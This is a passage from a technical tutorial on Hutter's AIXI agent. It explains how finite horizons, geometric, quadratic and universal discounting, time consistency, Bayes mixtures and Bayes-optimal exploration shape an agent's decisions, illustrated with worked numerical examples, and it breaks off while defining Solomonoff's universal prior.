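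The first defect has a remedy in well-behaved Markov decision processes, where the agent keeps returning to the same set of states. One can compare policies with equal averages by the difference in their total reward, called the differential gain. This comparison would count the effect of waiting a thousand cycles before training, which reduces total reward by 1,500. Hutter objects that in his more general environments the gain may oscillate instead of approaching any value, which is the same convergence problem as before. He accepts that the gain may also be infinite, because infinite gains can still be ranked.

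### Marginal or central?

In 2000, Hutter wrote that he was not sure how much the choice of the horizon m matters. It might matter little, provided that m is large enough and has a short description, such as 2 to the power of 2¹⁶, or it might be a central topic for his model and even for planning in any AI system. He repeated this doubt almost word for word in 2003.

One reason to want a very long horizon is that an agent with more time left can gain more from what it learns, so it is more often worth giving up immediate reward to experiment. Hutter suggested that most, if not all, problems of balancing experiments against immediate reward would vanish if the horizon were long enough or the prior general enough.

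But a very long horizon can do harm even if it is finite. With m = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, the agent in the holiday example should work for about 2³²⁷⁶⁸ days before it takes its first day off. An agent that runs for about 2³² cycles, as Hutter imagined, would therefore work for its whole existence and never take a day off. The choice of m can be marginal only if environments like this one are unimportant, which Hutter did not prove. He conjectured that an infinite horizon leads to correct behaviour in environments where distant events are sufficiently separate. The holiday environment may fall outside that class, because a day's work can affect rewards arbitrarily far in the future.

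A long horizon also requires more of an agent that has to learn. AIXI replaces the unknown μ with a mixture, a weighted average over all computable environments. Hutter's 2000 proof that the mixture's predictions become accurate covers only horizons that are short compared with the agent's age. An agent that looks ahead to the end of a fixed lifetime doesn't meet that condition for most of its life, and an immortal agent never meets it. Hutter supposed that errors about the distant future would influence the current action less and less.

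In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter reported that the predictions converge even when the horizon is unbounded, though possibly slowly. He now expected AIXI to be essentially independent of m, but had not proved it. In some special classes of environment one can safely let m go to infinity, but the universal mixture belongs to none of them. He nevertheless ranked the question of how AIXI depends on its parameters, including m, as the least important of 28 open problems.

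Later work has mostly avoided the question. For instance, *A Model-Free Universal AI* gives later rewards smaller weights whose sum is finite, so the agent can have an infinite lifetime and still have a finite total reward to maximise.

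## How should later rewards be discounted?

A discount function assigns each cycle k a nonnegative weight γₖ. The agent multiplies the reward in cycle k by γₖ before adding it to the total. The weights usually have a finite sum, so the total stays finite even if the agent runs forever.

The weight that remains at the start of cycle k is

Γₖ = γₖ + γₖ₊₁ + γₖ₊₂ + …

Hutter divides by this number to define the discounted value of the rewards still to come:

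Vₖ = (γₖrₖ + γₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + γₖ₊₂rₖ₊₂ + …) / Γₖ

If the rewards are random, the agent maximises the expected value of this expression. Dividing by Γₖ doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes values at different ages comparable. An agent that receives a reward of 1 in every cycle has a value of 1 at every age. Without the division, its value would fall towards zero as it aged because less weight remained.

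A fixed lifetime is the special case where γₖ is 1 up to cycle m and 0 afterwards. Then Γₖ = m − k + 1, and the discounted value is the average of the remaining rewards.

The recursion for a known environment needs only a small change. As Leike writes it, the value of an action is

Vₖ*(h a) = Σₑ μ(e | h a) · [γₖ · r + Γₖ₊₁ · Vₖ₊₁*(h a e)] / Γₖ

The value is a weighted average of the next reward and the value of everything after it. The next reward has weight γₖ/Γₖ, and the discount function determines how this weight changes with the agent's age k.

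### How far ahead the agent looks

With a discount function, rewards usually lose importance gradually, so there is no last cycle that counts. Hutter therefore defines the effective horizon as the smallest number of cycles h for which at most half of the remaining weight lies beyond them, that is, Γₖ₊ₕ ≤ ½Γₖ. He compares five kinds of discounting:

| Discounting | Weight γₖ | Remaining weight Γₖ | Effective horizon in cycle k |
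|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | 1 up to m, then 0 | m − k + 1 | (m − k + 1)/2 |
| Geometric | γᵏ, with γ below 1 | γᵏ/(1 − γ) | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | 1/k | k |
| Power | 1/k¹⁺ᵋ, with ε above 0 | about 1/(ε·kᵋ) | about (2^(1/ε) − 1)·k |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k·(ln k)²) | about 1/ln k | about k² |

Geometric discounting is the standard choice in reinforcement learning. Each cycle of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor γ, so the ratio Γₖ₊ₕ/Γₖ = γʰ doesn't depend on the agent's age k. With γ = 0.95, half of the remaining weight lies within about 14 cycles at any age, since ln 2/ln(1/γ) = 0.693/0.0513 ≈ 13.5.

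Under quadratic discounting, the horizon equals the agent's age. The weight 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so when we add up the weights from cycle k onwards, everything cancels except Γₖ = 1/k. Then Γₖ₊ₕ/Γₖ = k/(k + h), which is one half when h = k. An agent in cycle 1,000 looks about 1,000 cycles ahead, and the next reward makes up 1/1,001 of its value, compared with half in cycle 1.

The choice of one half is arbitrary, and Leike allows any other share. With γ = 0.95, 99 per cent of the weight lies within the next 90 cycles. Under quadratic discounting, an agent must look ahead 99 times its age to cover the same share. Leike also proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, ignoring all rewards from cycle m onwards changes a policy's value in cycle k by at most Γₘ/Γₖ. An agent with γ = 0.95 can therefore stop its calculation after 90 cycles and misjudge each policy's value by at most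 0.01.

### Geometric or quadratic?

Geometric discounting stops the immortal agent from waiting forever in the growing-prize example, where collecting in cycle k gives a reward of k/(k + 1). With γ = 0.95, the discounted prize is 0.643 in cycle 3, 0.652 in cycle 4 and 0.645 in cycle 5, so the agent collects in cycle 4, when the undiscounted prize is 0.8.

But the designer still has to choose γ, and with it a horizon. Hutter points out that for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. A horizon of 5 is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. If the designer lets γ approach 1 to avoid the choice, the agent again puts off collecting the prize. With γ = 0.999, it collects in cycle 31. As γ gets closer to 1, it collects later and later, and in the limit it never collects.

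Hutter recommends quadratic discounting because it doesn't require the designer to choose a time scale. He adds that people aged k years perhaps don't usually plan more than k years ahead. The horizon in seconds also doesn't depend on how finely we divide time, because halving the length of a cycle doubles both the agent's age and its horizon when they are measured in cycles.

However, a young quadratic agent is very short-sighted. In the growing-prize example, it collects immediately and gets 1/2. In the training example with an infinite lifetime, it earns in the first two cycles and starts training only in the third, whereas an agent with γ = 0.95 starts training at once. But a quadratic agent becomes more patient as it ages, while a geometric agent with γ below 4/7 never trains, however long it lives. The growing horizon also affects whether an agent that has to learn ends up acting optimally.

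### Which schemes are time-consistent?

An agent whose horizon grows with age might seem bound to change its plans. It doesn't have to, as Lattimore and Hutter show in *Time Consistent Discounting*. They allow the agent to use a different list of weights at every age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent in cycle k gives to a reward in cycle t. Their theorem states that the scheme is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a number αₖ such that

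d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for every t ≥ k.

At each age, the agent keeps its original weights for the remaining cycles, though it may multiply them all by the same number.

One direction of the proof is easy. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number, so the best policy stays the best.

For the other direction, suppose the ratio between two weights changes. In cycle 1, the agent gives a reward in cycle 10 twice the weight of a reward in cycle 20, but in cycle 5 it gives the earlier reward three times the weight of the later one. In cycle 5, it must choose between a reward of 0.4 in cycle 10 and a reward of 1 in cycle 20. In cycle 1, it plans to take the later reward, because 2 · 0.4 = 0.8 is less than 1. When cycle 5 comes, it takes the earlier one, because 3 · 0.4 = 1.2 is more than 1. Whenever a ratio changes, we can find two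 rewards that produce such a reversal. A time-consistent agent must therefore keep the ratio between every two weights the same, so its later weights are a rescaling of the first ones.

All five kinds of discounting in Hutter's table pass this test. Each gives every cycle a fixed weight, and dividing by Γₖ only rescales the weights. The agent with quadratic discounting that trains in cycle 3 had already planned in cycle 1 to do so. Any other discount function also gives a consistent scheme, and every consistent scheme comes from a discount function, up to rescaling.

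### Why delay alone leads to geometric discounting

Economists usually assume that the weight depends only on the delay, so that d(k, t) = f(t − k) for some function f. In 1955, Robert Strotz showed that geometric discounting is the only time-consistent scheme of this kind. He worked in continuous time, but the result for discrete cycles follows from the theorem in a few lines.

Take k = 2. The theorem requires f(t − 2) = α₂ · f(t − 1) for every t ≥ 2. If we write n for the delay t − 2, this becomes

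f(n + 1) = f(n)/α₂.

Each cycle of delay therefore multiplies the weight by the same factor, 1/α₂. If we call this factor γ, then f(n) = f(0) · γⁿ, which is geometric discounting.

People often don't behave this way. Many say they would rather have 110 dollars in 31 days than 100 dollars in 30 days. But after 30 days, they prefer 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow. A geometric discounter can't switch like this, because it compares 100 with 110γ both times.

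Some experimental studies explain the reversal by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward n days away has the weight 1/(1 + κn). The number κ determines how impatient the person is. With κ = 1, the values are:

| When the person chooses | 100 dollars | 110 dollars | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the first payment | 100/31 ≈ 3.23 | 110/32 ≈ 3.44 | 110 dollars |
| On the day of the first payment | 100 | 110/2 = 55 | 100 dollars |

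From a distance, one more day hardly matters, but when the first payment is due, waiting a day halves the value.

A quadratic agent also becomes less sensitive to a day's delay, but this happens as it ages and not because the payment is far off. Suppose 100 dollars are due in cycle 30 and 110 in cycle 31. The ratio of the later weight to the earlier one is 30/32 ≈ 0.94, and 0.94 · 110 is more than 100, so the agent prefers the later payment. It uses the same ratio in cycle 1 as in cycle 30, so it plans to wait for the 110 dollars and then does wait. If it is offered 100 dollars today or 110 tomorrow when it is 10 cycles old, it takes the 100, but it hasn't changed its plan, because that choice is about different cycles.

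### Small inconsistencies

A real program rounds its numbers, so even a geometric agent may not use exactly consistent weights. Lattimore and Hutter show that small deviations do little harm. They measure the distance D(j, k) between the weights used in cycles j and k by adding up the absolute differences, counting only cycles that are not yet past at the later of the two ages. They then compare two agents. One carries out the plan that was best in cycle 1, and the other follows, in every cycle, whichever plan its current weights favour. Judged by the weights of cycle 1, the second agent loses at most

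ε + D(1, t) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(t − 1, t).

Here t is the first cycle at which the original plan's expected remaining reward is at most ε. If rounding changes the weights by a total of 0.000001 from one cycle to the next and t is 1,001, the loss is at most ε + 0.002.

The bound also makes moving windows look less dangerous, provided that the agent discounts within the window. Suppose that an agent with γ = 0.95 plans exactly 90 cycles ahead in every cycle. Each move of the window only adds one more reward, which has very little weight. The bound is then about 2 per cent of Γ₁, the most the agent could collect if every reward were 1. In the failure described earlier, the window was two cycles long and every reward in it had full weight. Each move changed the weights by 1, which is more than the whole prize, so the bound guaranteed nothing.

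The bound can't be improved much. Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment in which the loss comes close to it, because the agent puts off a stream of good rewards a little longer in every cycle.

### An agent that knows it will change its mind

An agent that knows its weights will change can take this into account. Lattimore and Hutter, following earlier work in economics, treat the agent in each cycle as a separate player in a game. Each player chooses only the action for its own cycle and judges the outcome by its own weights.

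In their example, the agent in cycle 1 weights the rewards in cycles 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. In cycle 2, it will weight the rewards in cycles 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. In cycle 1, the agent can take a reward of 4 and nothing afterwards, or take 1 and choose again in cycle 2. If it chooses again, it can take 3 in cycle 2 and nothing afterwards, or 1 in cycle 2 and 3 in cycle 3.

| Rewards in cycles 1, 2, 3 | Value in cycle 1 | Value in cycle 2 of what remains |
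|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

An agent that believes it will stick to its plan chooses the third row, which is worth 9. In cycle 2, it prefers the second row and gets rewards that it had earlier valued at only 5. An agent that foresees this takes the reward of 4 immediately, which is worth 8.

The foresighted agent works backwards through the cycles, as in expectimax, but each player chooses the action that is best under its own weights. The resulting policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by deviating in its own cycle, whatever the history. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under their conditions on environments and weights, at least one such policy exists even if there are infinitely many players.

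But there may be several, and they can lead to different rewards. In the growing-prize example with a window of two cycles, there are exactly two. The agent is either ready to collect in every odd cycle, and gets 1/2 in cycle 1, or ready to collect in every even cycle, and gets 2/3 in cycle 2. Both are much better than waiting forever, but the players need a way to agree on one, and the agent must know all its future weights in advance. Lattimore and Hutter take this as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

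### A test on Atari games

Does inconsistency matter in practice? Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, compared consistent and inconsistent hyperbolic agents on 50 Atari games. They started from an agent that Fedus and colleagues published in 2019, which approximates the hyperbolic curve by a weighted sum of geometric ones:

1/(1 + κn) ≈ w₁γ₁ⁿ + w₂γ₂ⁿ + … + w₁₀γ₁₀ⁿ

This is convenient because standard methods can learn the value for each of the ten geometric discount factors. The agent then adds up the ten values using the weights w₁ to w₁₀. But it uses the same weights at every step of the game, so the hyperbolic curve restarts at each step. Its discounting therefore depends only on delay but isn't geometric, and by Strotz's result such an agent can't be consistent.

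At step t, Moghimi and colleagues' agent multiplies each weight wᵢ by γᵢᵗ and rescales the results to add up to one. The discount curve is therefore still measured from the start of the game. As the game continues, the weight shifts to the larger discount factors and the agent becomes more patient. With their value of κ = 0.05, the hyperbolic weight falls by about 5 per cent over the first step, but by only about 0.1 per cent per step after a thousand steps.

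Each agent trained three times on each game, for 40 million frames. The consistent agent did better than the inconsistent one in 39 of the 50 games, with a median improvement of 18.14 per cent and a mean of 39.89 per cent.

The consistent agent also had an unfair advantage, because it needs to know the step number and the original agent doesn't receive it. Moghimi and colleagues therefore gave the step number to a second inconsistent agent. The consistent agent still did better in 33 games, but its median improvement fell to 8.02 per cent, so knowing the step number may account for much of the original gap. Against an ordinary geometric agent with γ = 0.99, the consistent agent did better in 40 games, with a median improvement of 51.3 per cent, but the geometric agent didn't receive the step number either.

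The researchers did only three runs per game and trained for a fifth of the usual 200 million frames. They left out some particularly hard games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where long-term planning might matter most. They also measured performance by clipped rewards, which limit how much a single event can add to the score, rather than by actual game scores.

The theorem implies only that a consistent agent will keep to its plan, not that it will score more points. The consistent agent also becomes more patient during a game, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of consistency and patience. It does suggest that inconsistency harms an agent's performance in ordinary games too, not only in specially constructed examples.

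### Discounted and average reward

Hutter proves that the long-run average reward equals the limit of the discounted value Vₖ as the agent gets older, if both limits exist. This holds for any sequence of bounded rewards and any discount function whose weights never increase and have a finite sum.

One of the limits may exist without the other. If the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the average approaches 1/2. Under geometric discounting, the value is 1/(1 + γ) when the next reward is 1 and γ/(1 + γ) when it is 0. With γ = 0.95, it alternates between about 0.513 and 0.487 and never converges, because the agent's horizon stays the same length and the next reward always has a noticeable effect.

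An agent with quadratic discounting looks further ahead as it ages, and its value approaches 1/2. Near-harmonic discounting makes the horizon grow even faster, so the value can converge even for a sequence that has no long-run average. In the earlier sequence of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, the horizon covers more and more runs, and the value approaches 1/2.

Hutter shows that the relationship between the convergence of average and discounted value depends on how fast the horizon grows relative to the agent's age. He measures the horizon here by Γₖ/γₖ, which is closely related to the effective horizon. If it grows at least in proportion to age, the discounted value converges whenever the average does. If it grows at most in proportion to age, the average converges whenever the discounted value does. Power discounting, including quadratic discounting, meets both conditions,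 so either both limits exist or neither does.

The condition that weights never increase is necessary. If the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0, … and every odd cycle has weight zero, the discounted value is always 0, but the average reward tends to 1/2.

The theorem compares the two objectives only in the limit, so it doesn't make them interchangeable. In the growing-prize example, both limits are 0 whether or not the agent ever collects the prize, but only the discounted value gives the agent a reason to collect it.

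### Discounting without anything to adjust

Even power discounting doesn't quite give Hutter the parameter-free theory he wants, because the designer has to choose ε. The effective horizon is about equal to the agent's age when ε = 1 and about 1,023 times that age when ε = 0.1.

The universal discount avoids this choice by giving the reward in cycle k the weight

γₖ = 2^(−K(k)),

where K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the number k. Provided that no program is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1. The scheme is time-consistent because each cycle keeps its weight. The remaining weight Γₖ falls towards zero more slowly than any computable function that approaches zero, so the agent is extremely far-sighted in the long run.

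The universal discount also gives some distant cycles oddly more weight than earlier ones. A short program can print 2 to the power of a million, so the cycle with that number has more weight than most cycles whose numbers have a thousand digits. Because the weights sometimes increase, Hutter's theorem about averages doesn't apply. No program can compute K exactly, so the universal discount also violates Leike's assumption that the discount function is computable. It still leaves some choice, because K depends on the programming language. In a sufficiently odd language, a one-bit program could print any chosen number, which would give the cycle with that number a weight of one half.

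Shane Legg and Hutter suggested in 2007 that the agent needn't discount rewards. As *Time Consistent Discounting* explains, the environment can already favour early rewards by making later ones smaller, and it can include the risk that a postponed reward never arrives. For instance, an environment could give a reward of 0.95ᵏ in cycle k, and the agent would add up the rewards it receives. This allows more complicated preferences than any list of weights, since the reward for waiting can depend on what the agent has done. However, the designer can no longer make the agent more or less patient by changing the weights.

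The proposal also excludes environments that give a reward of 1 in every cycle forever, because the total would be infinite. Even when the total is finite, there may be no best policy, as the growing prize example shows.

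## How should the agent act when the environment is unknown?

The recursion for optimal values uses the true environment μ at every step, but the agent doesn't know μ. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) gives a general method for this case. The agent starts with a list of candidate environments and a weight for each, then plans as if the weighted average of the candidates were the true environment.

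### The mixture

The class of candidates is finite or countable, so one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each candidate ν has a positive prior weight w(ν), and the weights add up to 1. One can read w(ν) as the agent's degree of belief, before its first cycle, that ν is the true environment. Hutter assumes that the true environment μ is one of the candidates.

The mixture ξ is the weighted average of the candidates' probabilities:

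ξ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ)

The sum is over all candidates ν. After each percept, the agent adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule. If the history is h, the agent performs action a and then receives percept e, the new weight of ν is

w(ν | h a e) = w(ν | h) · ν(e | h a) / ξ(e | h a).

The denominator is the average probability of the percept under the current weights, Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h a). A candidate gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than this average, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. If it gave the percept probability zero, its weight becomes zero permanently. The agent's own action doesn't change the weights, because the agent chose it from the history alone. Aslanides rules out prior weights of 0 or 1, which no evidence could change.

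Suppose the agent in the training example isn't sure that training works. In world A, as before, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, and after a success "earn" gives 2.5 instead of 1. In world B, training never works. The agent gives A a prior weight of w and B a prior weight of 1 − w.

A failed attempt has probability 1/2 in A and 1 in B, so its probability in the mixture is w/2 + (1 − w) = 1 − w/2. After a failure, the weight of A is

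(w/2) / (1 − w/2) = w / (2 − w).

If w starts at 0.5, one failure lowers it to 0.33, a second to 0.2 and a third to 0.11. A single success raises it to 1. The agent learns nothing about training by earning, because "earn" gives an unskilled agent the same reward in both worlds.

In each candidate world, the chance of success is the same at every attempt, but in the mixture it falls from 0.25 at the first attempt to 0.17 at the second and 0.1 at the third. The mixture can therefore depend on the past even when none of the candidate worlds do.

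### Planning with the mixture

The mixture has the same form as an environment, since it gives the probability of the next percept from the history and the latest action. The agent can therefore use the same recursion as before, with ξ in place of μ:

Vₖ*(h a) = Σₑ ξ(e | h a) · [r + Vₖ₊₁*(h a e)]

A policy that always takes an action with the highest value is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected total reward under the agent's prior. AIXI is the special case in which the candidates are all computable environments and the prior gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

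As with AIμ, it makes no difference whether the agent chooses its whole policy before the first cycle or plans again in every cycle. Leike points out that the original plan already specifies an action for each history, chosen using the weights the agent would have after that history.

### A policy's value is an average

Write V(π, ν) for the expected total reward of policy π in environment ν over the whole lifetime. Hutter's theorem is that the value of any policy in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the candidates. To prove it, start from the definition of value and insert the definition of ξ:

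V(π, ξ) = Σₑ (r₁ + … + rₘ) · Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

Here Σₑ is a sum over all percept sequences e₁…eₘ, and a₁…aₘ are the actions that π prescribes along each sequence. These actions depend only on the percepts, so they are the same whichever candidate is true. We can therefore change the order of the two sums:

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · Σₑ (r₁ + … + rₘ) · ν(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

Changing the order is safe because there are only finitely many percept sequences and the rewards are bounded.

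With a lifetime of five cycles and w = 0.5, the theorem gives these values for four policies in the training example:

| Policy | World A | World B | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always earn | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Train at most once | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Train at most twice | 7.625 | 3 | 5.31 |
| Train at most three times | 7.75 | 2 | 4.88 |

The best policy is to make up to three attempts in world A and none in world B. The Bayes-optimal policy is to make one attempt, which isn't the best policy for either world.

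The theorem still holds after the first cycle, but with the updated weights. Suppose the agent has trained once and failed. Training once more and then earning is worth 5.25 in A and 3 in B, while earning in all four remaining cycles is worth 4. The updated weights are 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, so training again is worth 3.75 on average, and the agent earns instead. The original weights would give an average of 4.125, and the agent would wrongly train again.

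Hutter also shows that the optimal value in the mixture is never higher than the average of the candidates' own optimal values. An agent that found out at the start which world it was in would get 0.5 · 7.75 + 0.5 · 5 = 6.375 on average, which is 0.875 more than the 5.5 the Bayes-optimal agent gets without knowing this.

This loss can be very large. In an example from Hutter, the first action sends the agent either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. Action 0 leads to heaven in one candidate environment, and action 1 does in the other. If the two candidates have equal weight, every policy has a one in two chance of ending up in hell. The agent can learn which action is right only by taking one, and it cannot undo that choice.

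### Why exploration needs no separate rule

An agent that learns by trial and error must choose between exploitation (doing what currently looks best) and exploration (trying something else to learn from it). Many practical algorithms have a separate rule for exploring, such as acting at random in a small share of cycles. The Bayes-optimal agent has no such rule. Expectimax averages over the possible percepts and, after each one, picks the best action given what the agent has learned. The value of an informative action therefore includes the benefit of the better decisions it makes possible later.

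An invented example with two slot machines shows this. The first pays 0.6 in every cycle. The second either pays 1 in every cycle or never pays, with equal probability. The second machine pays only 0.5 on average, so an agent with one cycle left should choose the first. With ten cycles left, choosing the first machine every time gives 6. If the agent instead starts with the second machine, it learns after one cycle whether that machine pays. It then either stays and collects 10 in total, or switches and collects 0.6 in each of the other nine cycles, for a total of 5.4. The average is 7.7. Even with two cycles left, trying the second machine first gives an average of 1.3, compared with 1.2 for choosing the first machine both times.

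The credit disappears if the agent updates its weights between cycles but ignores future updates when it plans. Researchers call this shortcut the mean MDP. *EUBRL* (2025), a paper on exploration in Bayesian reinforcement learning, calls it simple yet effective, and it takes much less computation than full planning. But with the slot machines, such an agent expects the second machine to pay 0.5 in each of the ten cycles, or 5 in total, so it never tries that machine. In the training example, the shortcut happens to give the right actions, because a successful attempt brings the skill as well as the knowledge.

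The Bayes-optimal policy explores whenever exploring raises the expected total reward, and stops when it no longer does. Leike warns against treating this policy as pure exploitation, although he often does so himself for convenience. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver who doesn't know how slippery the track is. The best driver first brakes a few times to find out, although this makes the first lap slower.

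### When is training worth a try?

For which weights w should an unskilled agent with a lifetime of m cycles train in the first cycle? Earning in every cycle gives m. Suppose instead that the agent trains once and then earns, whatever happens. The attempt succeeds with probability w/2 and raises the reward in each of the m − 1 later cycles by 1.5, so this plan is worth

(m − 1) · (1 + 0.75w).

That is more than m exactly when

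w > 4 / (3(m − 1)).

The agent could follow other plans, but they don't change the rule. It could earn first and train later, but it would learn nothing about training by waiting. Making the attempt one cycle earlier gains 1.5 if it succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, so an agent that is going to train should start at once. It could also try again after a failure. By then w is lower and fewer cycles remain, so a second attempt isn't worth making unless the first was worth making on its own.

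| Lifetime m | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train first if w exceeds | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.013 |

With w = 0.5, an agent with a lifetime of three cycles earns throughout, and one with a lifetime of five trains in the first cycle. If that attempt fails, w falls to 0.33. The threshold with four cycles left is 0.44, so the agent stops training.

An agent with a lifetime of 100 cycles and the same prior makes up to seven attempts. Its expected total reward is about 244 in world A, compared with 245 for an agent that knew the truth, and 93 in world B. The average is about 168, compared with 100 for an agent that never trains. A failed attempt reduces total reward by 1 regardless of lifetime, but the benefit of a success grows with the number of cycles left. A longer horizon therefore makes exploration worthwhile even when success is unlikely.

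In world A, there is a 1/128 chance that all seven attempts fail. The agent then earns for the rest of its life and never discovers its mistake, although stopping was the right decision under its prior. Its weight for A stays at 1/129 because it gets no new evidence, and the threshold rises as the remaining cycles run out.

A worse problem arises if the true environment isn't among the candidates. Suppose training always fails nine times and works on the tenth attempt. The agent gives up after seven attempts, however long its owner is willing to wait, because neither of its two candidates describes this pattern. Hutter addresses this by including every computable environment among the candidates.

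### Bayesian bandits

Researchers had studied this kind of planning long before AIXI, first in the multi-armed bandit problem, where a gambler must choose which of several slot machines to play in each cycle without knowing their payout probabilities. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) gives the practical example of an online shop that doesn't know how customers will respond to its advertisements. The shop can show the advertisement that currently seems most profitable, or try others to learn more.

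The Bayesian approach is to give each machine's payout probability a prior and maximise the expected total reward. If all probabilities between 0 and 1 are equally likely at first, the chance that a machine pays next time after s wins and f losses is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). The win and loss counts for each machine therefore summarise everything the gambler has learned.

With many machines, the number of combinations of counts soon becomes enormous. In 1979, John Gittins found a way to avoid searching through them when the gambler discounts geometrically. The gambler calculates a number for each machine separately, now called its Gittins index, and always plays the machine with the highest index. The index is the fixed payment per cycle that would make the gambler indifferent between taking that payment forever and trying the machine first, with the option of switching to the payment later.

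For the machine that pays either always or never, the index λ satisfies

λ = 0.5 + 0.5 · γ · λ, so λ = 1/(2 − γ).

With γ = 0.95, the index is about 0.95, although the machine's average payout is 0.5. The difference is the value of what the gambler may learn. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the index is exactly 0.5.

Gittins's method works because playing one machine leaves the others unchanged. In Hutter's problem, an action can change everything that follows, so the choices can't in general be separated this way. Hutter still uses bandits to argue that AIXI is optimal by construction. Many people regard the Gittins solution as optimal simply because it maximises expected reward under a reasonable prior, and AIXI does the same for a much larger class of environments. He acknowledges that other solutions can be justified even for bandits. The comparison also assumes that AIXI's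 prior over environments is as reasonable as a uniform prior over payout probabilities, but AIXI's prior is harder to defend.

### Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes

The same idea works for an unknown Markov decision process. The agent adds its current beliefs to the state, which gives a larger process whose probabilities it knows. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) credits this construction, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, to Duff (2002).

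*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) defines the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process using the history instead of the agent's beliefs. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is its average over all candidate processes, weighted by how likely each process is given the history. This is Hutter's mixture for a particular class of candidates, except that the prior may cover a continuous range of processes, so an integral replaces the sum.

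If the agent sees every state, it can often replace the history with counts of how often each action has led from one state to another. In the training example, an unskilled agent needs to know only how many attempts have failed and how many cycles remain. Hutter's candidate environments need not have recurring states, so his agent has to keep the whole history.

Researchers still use Bayes-adaptive processes. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) applies them to an agent that maximises its probability of meeting a formal specification rather than maximising its reward. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) uses them to decide how many attempts a language model makes at each question during training. The probability of a correct answer is unknown, like the payout probability of a slot machine, and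 the belief about it again has a success parameter and a failure parameter.

The main obstacle is computation. *VariBASed* (2026) describes exact planning over states and beliefs as intractable for most interesting problems. Tracking the beliefs is usually intractable too. The designer still has to supply a reasonable prior.

### Planning for one environment at a time

Planning as if the single candidate with the highest current weight were true would take less computation, but it can make the agent explore too little or too much. Suppose that w = 0.4 and the agent has a lifetime of 100 cycles. World B is more likely, so the agent earns in every cycle and collects 100, although a single attempt at training would raise its expected total to 128.7. Because it never trains, it also never receives any evidence against B. With w = 0.6 and a lifetime of three cycles, the agent trains and its expected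 total is 2.9, although earning in every cycle would give it 3.

A related agent plans for the simplest candidate that the evidence hasn't ruled out. Aslanides calls it the MDL agent, after the principle of minimum description length. It has trouble when outcomes are random, because an unlikely percept doesn't rule a candidate out. If it regarded A as the simpler of the two worlds, it would keep planning for A however many failures it observed. In world B, with a lifetime of 100 cycles, it would train 98 times and collect a total of 2.

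Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for bandits in 1933, chooses the candidate at random instead. The agent draws one environment with probabilities equal to the current weights, follows the best policy for it for a while, and then draws again. With w = 0.5 and a lifetime of five cycles, an agent that draws only once has an expected total reward of 4.94, which is less than it would get by never training. Drawing again in every cycle raises this to 5.13, still below the Bayes-optimal 5.5. However, the agent never stops trying entirely, which matters for the method's long-run guarantees. After seven failures, it still draws world A with probability 1/129.

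Guez and colleagues also sample environments, but only to plan. Their program draws a candidate from the current beliefs, simulates one possible future in it, and repeats this many times before choosing an action. The averages over these simulations converge to the Bayes-optimal values as the number of simulations grows. On a small standard problem called Double-loop, the program collected an average reward of 387.6. An earlier method that draws one model at each step and acts on it had scored 377, but its computing time was not reported.

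Aslanides compared approximate versions of the agents in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid, where one tile dispensed a reward with probability 0.75. Thompson sampling was much slower to get started than the Bayesian agent, and in 50 runs it never found the dispenser before cycle 50. He attributes this to its tendency to commit to irrelevant plans. Thompson sampling still did better than Q-learning with random exploration.

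On a random grid, the Bayesian agent earned clearly less reward than two agents that seek surprising percepts instead of reward, and Aslanides had no good explanation. This doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees the highest average reward over the prior for an agent that plans exactly. His agent planned approximately over a short horizon, and this test used a single maze.

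## What is the universal prior, and how much does its choice matter?

AIXI takes its prior over computable environments from the theory of prediction that Solomonoff published in 1964, in which there are no actions.

### Solomonoff's prior for prediction

Solomonoff's theory starts from a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, including programs that imitate other machines. Suppose that we toss a fair coin to choose each bit of the program and let the machine run. The universal prior of a string x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

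ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

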